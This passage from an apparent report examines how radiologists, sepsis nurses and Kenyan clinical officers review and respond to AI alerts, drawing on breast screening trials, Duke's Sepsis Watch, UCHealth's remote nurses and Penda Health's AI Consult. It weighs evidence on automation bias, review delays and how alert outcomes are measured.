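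One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists and 269 for all three readers together. A later paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), examined how the panels handled flags from different readers. The table uses the paper's counts, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Recalled by the panel | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers per 1,000 flagged scans |
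|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 4.8 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10.1 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14.3 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 96.5 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by AI alone. Yet the women they recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Similarly, panels recalled more than half of the women whom two radiologists had flagged without the AI tool, and only 2.5% of those women had cancer.

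Cancers per flagged scan is a fairer measure of the flags themselves, because the share of recalled women with cancer depends on how selective the panel is. A panel that recalls only the most alarming 5% of AI flags will find cancer in many of those women, however poor the other flags are. Per flagged scan, the AI tool's advantage shrinks from sixfold to twofold, with 10.1 cancers per 1,000 scans against 4.8 for those flagged by one radiologist alone. Such a flag was a weak signal, since the panels found cancer in these women at about the same rate as in everyone who came for screening.

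Even this measure counts only the cancers found in women whom the panels recalled. The panels did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI tool had flagged, and nobody knew then how many of them had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues see the difference in recalls as a sign that radiologists rely more on a colleague's opinion than on the software's output. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they also allow that the signs only the AI tool picks up may be harder for a radiologist to see. The AIMS results make this second explanation quite plausible.

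A German study gives a hint about whether the Stockholm panels missed cancers in those 1,800 women. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI tool read 15,356 scans. The AI tool sent 861 extra cases to the consensus meeting, which led to 149 more recalls and the detection of 10 more cancers. The German panels therefore recalled 17% of the scans that only the AI tool had flagged, nearly four times the Swedish share, but found 11.6 cancers per 1,000 of these scans, close to the 10.1 in Stockholm. If the two tools and groups of women were similar, more recalls in Stockholm would have found few extra cancers. But with 10 cancers in one study and 19 in the other, the true rates could easily differ by a factor of two.

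Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow up interval cancers in Stockholm once enough time had passed, and the results should show which explanation is right. The key comparison is between the 1,800 women sent home after a flag from the AI tool and the 1,595 sent home after a flag from one radiologist. If the first group later has clearly more cancers, the panels were too quick to dismiss the AI tool's flags. The researchers would also need to check whether the cancers grew where the tool had placed its marks, because AIMS showed that it can correctly flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong spot.

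Some of the extra cancers may also matter less than others. The researchers found invasive cancers, which can spread, in 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.1% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The gap is still large, but smaller than when all cancers are counted.

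Radiologists also distrust AI flags outside breast screening. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI software to look for bleeding in the brain. Half trusted the software when it agreed with their reading, but only two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. The software can't correct many mistakes if radiologists trust it only when it agrees with them. But fewer than a fifth thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, so some of the distrust may have been justified.

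### Reading first and seeing the AI second

In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, radiologists saw the AI suggestion while deciding, and wrong suggestions badly misled them. The PRAIM study in Germany used a different order. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women, 260,739 of them with help from software from the company Vara. The software has a feature the company calls a safety net, which was set to respond to the most suspicious 1.5% of scans.

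The radiologist first reads the scan without any marks from the AI tool. An alert appears only if she calls the scan normal and the AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. The alert outlines the suspicious area, and she must then look again and accept or reject the suggestion. If she accepts it, the scan goes to the consensus conference like any other suspicious scan.

| Step | Number of scans |
|---|---|
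| AI tool rated the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared after a normal reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher share than for the AI flags in Stockholm. One reason is that the German software was set to raise far fewer alerts. Each alert also had to pass two human checks before it led to a recall. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts, and about half of those they accepted ended without a recall. Over a third of the resulting recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

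This order protects against automation bias in two ways. First, a radiologist in PRAIM has to search the whole image and commit to a reading before any alert can appear. If she saw a box before forming an opinion, she would tend to look there first and might neglect the rest of the image, and if she saw no box, she might relax. Second, the alert can make her reconsider a scan she called normal, but it can't make her drop a suspicion. If she accepts a false alarm, the conference can still stop the recall. Gaube and colleagues suspected that much of the harm from wrong advice comes from seeing it too early, a problem this design addresses.

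PRAIM did not measure how much it helped to show alerts after the radiologist's reading, because no group saw them beforehand. Some radiologists may also read less carefully when they know that software will catch their worst mistakes.

The software also put a "normal" tag on the 57% of scans it rated least suspicious, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may usefully exploit automation bias by discouraging needless recalls.

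The same tag might also discourage necessary recalls. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with the tag. In the control group, where the software had classified the scans but the viewer did not display the result, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. Omission errors of this kind would be expected when people see a reassuring label first, but the numbers are small and the two groups of scans may have differed in other ways, so the difference is only a hint.

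After adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. The 204 cancers found through alerts are about 0.8 per 1,000, so the safety net could explain most of the difference. The adjustment matters because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose the viewer for each scan. Some read the scans tagged "normal" with the AI software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

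About 30% of the cancers found through alerts were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would spread. Finding more of these may spare some women an invasive cancer and lead to unnecessary treatment for others. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and follow-up over two to three years should show how many of those women had cancer. This will test for under-reliance on the AI among reviewers who formed their own opinion before seeing its output.

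American clinics have no second reader, but some have built a similar check. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* describes software at 109 facilities that picks out findings the radiologist may have missed and sends them to a breast imaging specialist. The software also marks suspicious areas during the first reading, so the radiologist sees an image that is already marked. But the specialist is a different person and has no earlier decision to defend.

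### One reader for most scans

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest evidence that AI can help a screening programme as a whole, because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan.

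The final results came out in January 2026. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (74%) in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that this difference was not statistically significant, although many reports presented it as a 12% reduction. The trial does show that women were no worse off with one reader for most scans, which is reassuring.

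MASAI tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show which of them led radiologists to find the extra cancers, or how far radiologists followed the software. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope that her team is running the same software on the control group's scans to find out how it changes radiologists' readings (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

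Updating the AI software can also change which women get a second reader, even if the programme keeps the same score-based rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%.

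Other researchers have radiologists read the scans that the AI tool is uncertain about. Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands found that this could cut radiologists' work by 38% without changing recalls or cancer detection, as Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. But radiologists made more mistakes on the scans the tool was unsure about.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

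A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went furthest in removing human readers. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the software cleared scans it classed as low risk, with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every scan also had the ordinary double reading, so the women did not depend on the software alone.

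The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so the strategy failed the trial's noninferiority test for recalls. The increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

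The lack of a panel in Córdoba may help explain the extra recalls. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, the programme has no consensus or arbitration, and one reader's suspicion is enough for a recall. A radiologist who accepted a false AI mark could therefore cause a recall that a panel might have stopped. In London, panels rejected nearly three-quarters of the AI tool's false recalls.

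*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. For 10 of the 11, only one of the two radiologists in the standard strategy had spotted the cancer, so these were probably subtle cases. The company's counts imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, but the published detection rates work out at about 30 more, so the company may have counted differently. The company says regulators have not cleared the software for use without a human reader.

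The trial could count the misses only because radiologists read every scan. A programme that adopted the filter to save time would no longer have those readings. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software. Auditing a sample of cleared scans would be a more direct check, but the sample would have to be very large. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found only one cancer in about 4,300 scans that the software had classed as normal. If the Spanish filter is equally good, radiologists auditing 1,000 cleared scans would probably find no cancers, and might well find none even if the filter were missing twice as many.

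## Sepsis alerts at Duke: a nurse reviews the chart before the doctor is called

A patient with sepsis can get much worse in a few hours, so an alert can't wait a week for review the way a mammogram can. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, about one in five admitted patients develop sepsis, and about one in ten of those die in hospital, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). The hospital began using a tool called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital reviews the alerts and phones the doctor in charge of the patient.

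### From a red card to a phone call

Every hour, the software estimates how likely each adult emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, blood tests, medical history and the drugs the patient has received. A patient who scores above 60% appears on the nurse's tablet as a red card. Every five minutes, the software also checks which patients already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis and shows them as black cards. An emergency department with about 200 visits a day typically gets about 14 black cards and seven red ones daily (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe the full workflow in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). About four in five red cards are false alarms.

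The nurse belongs to the rapid response team, which helps patients who deteriorate anywhere in the hospital. She reads the patient's record and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor confirms that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the patient's card to a treatment list. If they agree that sepsis is unlikely, she moves it to a list of screened patients. If it is too early to tell, she keeps the patient on a watch list.

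For patients on the treatment list, she then checks that staff complete the "bundle", a set of steps that US hospitals must report on to Medicare, the public insurer for older people. Within three hours, the patient should have had antibiotics, blood cultures and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. More steps are due within six hours. If a doctor has ordered antibiotics but nobody has given them, she calls the bedside nurse.

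The designers had told nurses to phone about every red and black card. The nurses themselves added an unplanned step, a chart review before the call, so that they could answer the doctors' questions. These nurses had less power than the reviewers in Mr Osei's hospital or the breast screening panels. A Sepsis Watch nurse is not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis, and at first she could not dismiss an alert without speaking to the doctor.

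The hold applies only to the warning. Emergency doctors do not see the tablet, but they can start antibiotics whenever they suspect sepsis themselves.

### Why the bedside doctor does not get the alert

Duke's earlier system sent warnings straight to the staff treating the patient. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of all its notifications. It did not improve patients' outcomes.

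Clinicians also told the designers that most failures came after somebody had recognised sepsis. Figures from the months before the launch support this. Of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis, about 90% had blood cultures within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics and 51% had all three items. A pop-up doesn't help when a doctor ordered an antibiotic two hours ago and nobody has given it, so the hospital needed someone to follow each patient.

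Rapid response nurses had intensive care experience, and earlier research had linked rapid response teams to better sepsis care. Because the nurses also had other patients, the designers considered one nurse's workload when they set the cut-off for a red card, and aimed for no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. The VHA, by contrast, lowered its STORM cut-off, and its review teams had to handle the longer list.

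### Phoning a doctor she has never met

Before Sepsis Watch, these nurses had hardly worked with the emergency doctors. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors in early 2019. Four of the 15 had helped to design the programme, so the group may have been more favourable than most. Even so, the nurses described an awkward start. Some doctors asked who the nurses were and whether the call had to do with a lawsuit. These doctors worried that a patient they had decided not to treat would turn out to have sepsis, and that the call would count against them in court.

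The nurses found ways to make the calls go better. They discussed several patients from one part of the department in a single call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They mentioned something from the chart early on to show that they had looked at the case. Doctors told Sandhu that they found a person harder to ignore than a pop-up, though one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow".

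Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" and argue that it often goes unseen and undervalued. It included judging a doctor's mood before pressing a point, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Hospitals have to pay for the time this work takes. In the four weeks before the launch, Duke's staff spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two groups, and then trained nurses one to one on their shifts. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and trainees.

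Doctors also asked why the software had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The chart review partly made up for this, because the nurse could point to findings in the chart, such as a rising lactate.

Even when nurses were tactful, they lacked authority with the doctors. One nurse told Sandhu that urging an emergency doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", because the doctors did not know the nurses or what they did. Another said she never argued, since the doctor had seen the patient and she had seen only a screen. Her caution is reasonable when most red cards are false alarms. But if a doctor wrongly dismisses a true alert, the nurse may be the only other person who knows about it, and she cannot correct the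 mistake if she never argues. A hospital could let her ask a second senior doctor to look at any patient she is still worried about. If the department agreed to this in advance, she would be following a rule when she questioned the decision of a doctor she did not know.

Some of the doctors' scepticism was justified. One said he could bet money that a call would come an hour after he ordered blood cultures. The model uses doctors' orders as inputs because they make its predictions more accurate, so some alerts only repeat a suspicion the doctor already has. Another doctor had at least two patients go to intensive care without getting a call about them. Several wanted to hear about sepsis cases they had missed but the software had caught, much as the London breast screening panels needed to hear about the cancers they had turned down. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about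 patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

### Twice the bundle compliance

Duke reports a large improvement. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that three-hour bundle compliance has doubled since the launch, and the institute's *Sepsis Watch* page compares the six-month pilot with the average of the previous two years. Neither source gives the rates or the number of deaths.

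The doubling comes from the figures Duke reports to Medicare, which hospitals compile from a random selection of charts. It cannot refer to the 51% of emergency patients who had all three items before the launch, since twice that would exceed 100%. A doubling from a low starting point is still good news, but we can tell little from it about how many more emergency patients got their antibiotics on time.

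The rollout was not randomised. MedPath, which copies trial registrations, lists Duke's trial as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group. Sendak and colleagues decided against randomising, partly because the same few trained nurses would have influenced the care of both groups. So nobody can separate the effect of Sepsis Watch from the effects of other changes. Duke's leaders were paying close attention to sepsis, the government was starting to publish hospitals' results, and frontline staff began to receive weekly reports on their own performance.

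Even if Sepsis Watch caused the whole improvement, the nurse's reminders may have mattered more than her review. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a randomised trial in which automated pages alone improved compliance. The pages went to clinicians whose patients were about to miss the three-hour deadline.

Better compliance also does not necessarily save lives. When the US introduced its national sepsis measure, hospitals completed more of the steps, but patients' outcomes did not meaningfully improve (Su and Shah, 2021, *Sepsis performance measure implementation not associated with clinical outcomes improvement*).

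### Colorado's remote nurses

UCHealth, a hospital group based in Colorado, also began by sending alerts to bedside staff. A three-month pilot brought no improvement, according to The Colorado Sun (2023). Staff said they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick and found it hard to think about someone who might get sick in 12 hours. Some were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of late alerts.

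UCHealth kept its software very sensitive and moved the alerts to intensive care nurses in an office building, who each watch up to 500 patients. The table compares them with Duke's nurses.

| | Duke | UCHealth |
|---|---|---|
| What the nurse can check | The patient's record | The record, and the room by camera |
| Whether she can dismiss an alert alone | Not at first | Yes |
| Whom she contacts | The senior emergency doctor | Bedside staff or a rapid response team |
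| Share of alerts that are right before review | About 20% of red cards | About 2% to 3% |

The last row comes from UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022), which reports 61 flagged patients a day for every one or two who deteriorated, from sepsis or another cause. More than half of the patients the nurses call about are on course to deteriorate within 12 hours, which would mean about two to four calls a day instead of 61.

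The nurses' filtering is impressive, but this account leaves out what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. A nurse who rejects more than nine alerts in ten could easily reject a correct one. UCHealth could check for such mistakes much faster than a breast screening programme can, because it would know within a day how many patients with dismissed alerts had gone to intensive care.

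UCHealth's arrangement also avoids much of the authority problem at Duke. A remote nurse usually calls another nurse and can send a rapid response team herself, so she does not have to persuade a busy doctor first.

UCHealth's estimates of lives saved need more caution. In 2022 it put the number at 211 a year. In 2023 it claimed 375 from sepsis alerts and more than 800 from other warning tools. Its latest estimate is "at least 1,000" sepsis deaths prevented a year, based on a comparison with hospitals that have average death rates (UCHealth, 2025). The estimate therefore includes the effects of everything else UCHealth does well, and of any difference in how sick its patients are. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with one or two deteriorations a day, or 365 to 730 a year, unless the 61 daily flags came from only part of the group.

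Treatment times are easier to measure. UCHealth says the wait for antibiotics fell from 94 minutes to 45 by 2022, and Becker's Hospital Review's *UCHealth expands virtual sepsis monitoring* gives a later figure of 27 minutes. These too are the organisation's own before-and-after figures. The remote centre handled 95.4% of inpatient sepsis alerts in the 2026 financial year, according to UCHealth's *Creating space and time for the art of nursing* (2026).

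### Alerts that nobody screens first

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to nurse-screened or direct sepsis alerts. Duke and UCHealth both had better results after they added a nurse to screen the alerts, but several hospitals have reported good results without one.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, seen before and after two San Diego emergency departments began showing alerts to nurses. The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). In north-west London, patients flagged by a digital alert had a 14% lower risk of dying in hospital and were 35% more likely to get antibiotics within an hour, according to *Digital Sepsis Alert*, ARC Northwest London's summary of the evaluation.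 Neither result comes from a randomised trial.

Some randomised evidence also supports direct alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. However, only three of the review's 11 studies assessed care or patient outcomes after the alerts went live.

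*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a more radical arrangement, in which software automatically calls the rapid response team when any patient seems to be deteriorating. The change was associated with fewer deaths and more call-outs. The first human check happens at the bedside, so each false alarm takes more staff time, but no time is lost on the phone.

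These results weaken the case that a nurse must always screen sepsis alerts. The direct alerts at Duke and UCHealth may have failed mainly because there were too many of them. If so, a more accurate model might need less screening. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes the SEPTIC trial, which tests alerts to nurses and to prescribers, with 25,668 emergency patients in four groups. The trial should help show who ought to get a direct alert, but none of its groups has a separate reviewer.

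### How long an alert can wait

Reviewing a sepsis alert takes time that the patient may not have. UCHealth's head of remote nursing told The Colorado Sun that each hour of delay raises mortality by 10%, while other estimates are nearer 4%. Of 1,000 patients with red alerts, about 200 would develop sepsis, and about 20 of those would die at Duke's usual rate. If holding the alerts for review delayed everyone's treatment by an hour, roughly one or two more patients would die. The true number is probably lower, because doctors spot many cases themselves and a red card, unlike a black one, can appear hours before sepsis develops.

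Duke's nurses sometimes needed an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. Some also waited for more results before calling, because they felt uneasy phoning about a patient with an almost empty chart. These delays used up some of the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

Published descriptions of Sepsis Watch mention no deadline for the call. According to Duke Health, the three-hour and six-hour timers start only when the doctor decides to treat, so they do not cover the wait before that decision. Managers got a weekly figure for the median time patients spent on the first list, but a median can be short even when a few patients wait for hours.

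A hold on a sepsis alert therefore needs a time limit, and the limit should depend on the patient. International guidelines already base the timing of antibiotics on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock, as Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) note in *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups*. If a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the doctor should get the alert immediately while the nurse reads the chart, in the same order that the Turkish laboratory uses for critical values. Alerts for other patients can wait for a short review. One emergency department gives nurses ten minutes to assess the patient after a rule-based alert, according to *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*.

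The hospital also has to decide what happens if the time for review runs out. For a sepsis alert, the safest rule is to pass the warning on unreviewed to the bedside nurse, and to another doctor if the first does not answer. The hospital should not start antibiotics automatically, because most patients with a red card would not need them. If an unreviewed output recommends refusing or stopping a treatment, the hospital should instead hold it back and leave the patient's care as it is.

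A dismissal also needs a time limit, because a patient who looks well at noon may have sepsis by 4 p.m. The first version of Sepsis Watch had a "snooze" function that could hide a patient from the nurse for 12 hours. The designers removed it in early 2019 so that every patient stayed visible.

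## Primary care in Kenya: red alerts that the treating clinician must open

Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, sends its AI alerts straight to the treating clinician, who alone decides what to do about them. Duke, by contrast, put a nurse between the sepsis software and the doctor. The treating clinician at Penda is usually a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, and who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

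### From a button to a pop-up

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, launched in February 2024, the clinician had to press a button to get the advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when they felt confident about a case, so it could not help them when they were wrong about those cases.

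Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians check 1,469 visits in which clinicians had pressed the button. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 of these visits, and in 67 of those (58%) it appeared in the final notes. Clinicians took up only about 22% of the advice that would have made their plans safer.

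Clinicians may have seemed to prefer bad advice to good because the bad advice took less effort to follow. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the software had mostly failed to flag an error, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician "adopts" advice like that by doing nothing, whereas she has to change her plan to benefit from a correction.

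The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the tests or the prescription, and checks everything she has written so far. It returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that she may open, or a red pop-up that she must open and acknowledge before she can go on. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which the clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The software flagged that the blood test also showed anaemia, which the notes did not mention, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

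Penda first planned to run the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

### An objection to her own decision

A red alert is a flag with a very weak hold. The clinician can't move on in the record until she acknowledges it, but she can do so without changing the prescription. At Penda, the software checks the clinician's decision, and the same clinician then judges whether the software is right. Nobody calls in a second person, whatever she decides. In Mr Osei's hospital, by contrast, a cardiologist who was not treating him checked the software's result.

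The treating clinician has some advantages over a separate reviewer, because she has met the patient and can ask another question or listen to the chest again within a minute. Ignoring an alert is also sometimes right. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. But the treating clinician also has an earlier decision to defend and other patients waiting.

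The closest parallel is the alert in the German breast screening study, which also prompts the radiologist to reconsider her own decision. In that study, if she accepts the alert, the case still goes to a consensus conference, a step that Penda doesn't have.

### Fewer errors, by a strict standard

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits between the two groups. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in the background so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

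In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They avoided one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The tool costs a few cents per patient.

By the same figures, the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Either care was poor in about half of visits or the raters were strict. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The blinding protects against some of the bias this could cause, but the raters may have been able to tell from longer notes which clinicians had the tool.

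### Visits left in red

If a clinician changes her plan after a red alert, the software checks the new plan and will probably return yellow or green. Penda therefore tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red.

In the first weeks, this rate was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so making the pop-up compulsory had achieved very little. Managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and turned to how staff responded to them. They discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. They also sent each clinician her own left-in-red rate and a comparison with her colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them.

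| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with the tool | 35–40% | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, alerts hidden | 35–40% | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

The coaching probably caused much of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it. During the first month, the software was often slow and some red alerts did not appear reliably. Penda's engineers fixed these faults at about the time the coaching started, and clinicians had also had more practice by then. The study had no randomly assigned group without coaching, so it can't separate these effects. Still, the VHA's experience with STORM also suggests that the coaching helped, since regular monitoring was associated with more completed reviews and a formal warning was not.

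The left-in-red rate is seriously flawed as a target because it counts a clinician's sound decision to reject an alert as a failure. The physicians' ratings show how often this might matter. They cover visits with and without visible alerts, sorted by the colour of the last check on the diagnosis or treatment.

| Colour of the last check | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
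|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours do carry information. But the raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. A manager who pushes every clinician to end no visits in red will get some of them to change correct diagnoses. The best tenth of clinicians reached zero by the end of the study, but that rate alone can't show whether their care had improved or they were just following the software more often. There is some evidence that clinicians with the tool were learning to avoid some problems before the software flagged them, since the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%.

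A green tick is no guarantee either, since a fifth of the diagnoses that passed were wrong in the raters' view.

### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Each group included one death, and reviewers judged that both might have been prevented if the clinician had seen the alerts and acted on them.

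One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the treating clinician was in the group that could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This clinician had the tool, but the death occurred in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged alerts, so nobody knows whether this clinician saw the warning.

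Nearly half of all visits started with a red alert, so finding one before a death is weaker evidence than it seems. These two cases are more persuasive because the alerts were about the right problem. The infant's case is also the best argument for calling a second person. If an alert about low oxygen had also gone to a nurse in the clinic, the child's safety would not have depended on the treating clinician alone.

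Sending every unresolved alert to a colleague would take a lot of clinicians' time. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, or 1,100 a day. If 20% end in red and each review takes five minutes, the 220 or so daily reviews would take about 18 hours. Starting with the few alerts that warn of immediate danger would take much less time.

### The trial with 103 clinical officers

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial to test whether AI Consult benefits patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

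Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. As with deaths in the STORM trial, the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. Here, the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics is a visible reason to adjust. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted odds but not the patient counts, since slightly more patients had failures with the tool.

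A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the documented care from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool, and the notes were more complete. The researchers found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. It rated 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions were not justified.

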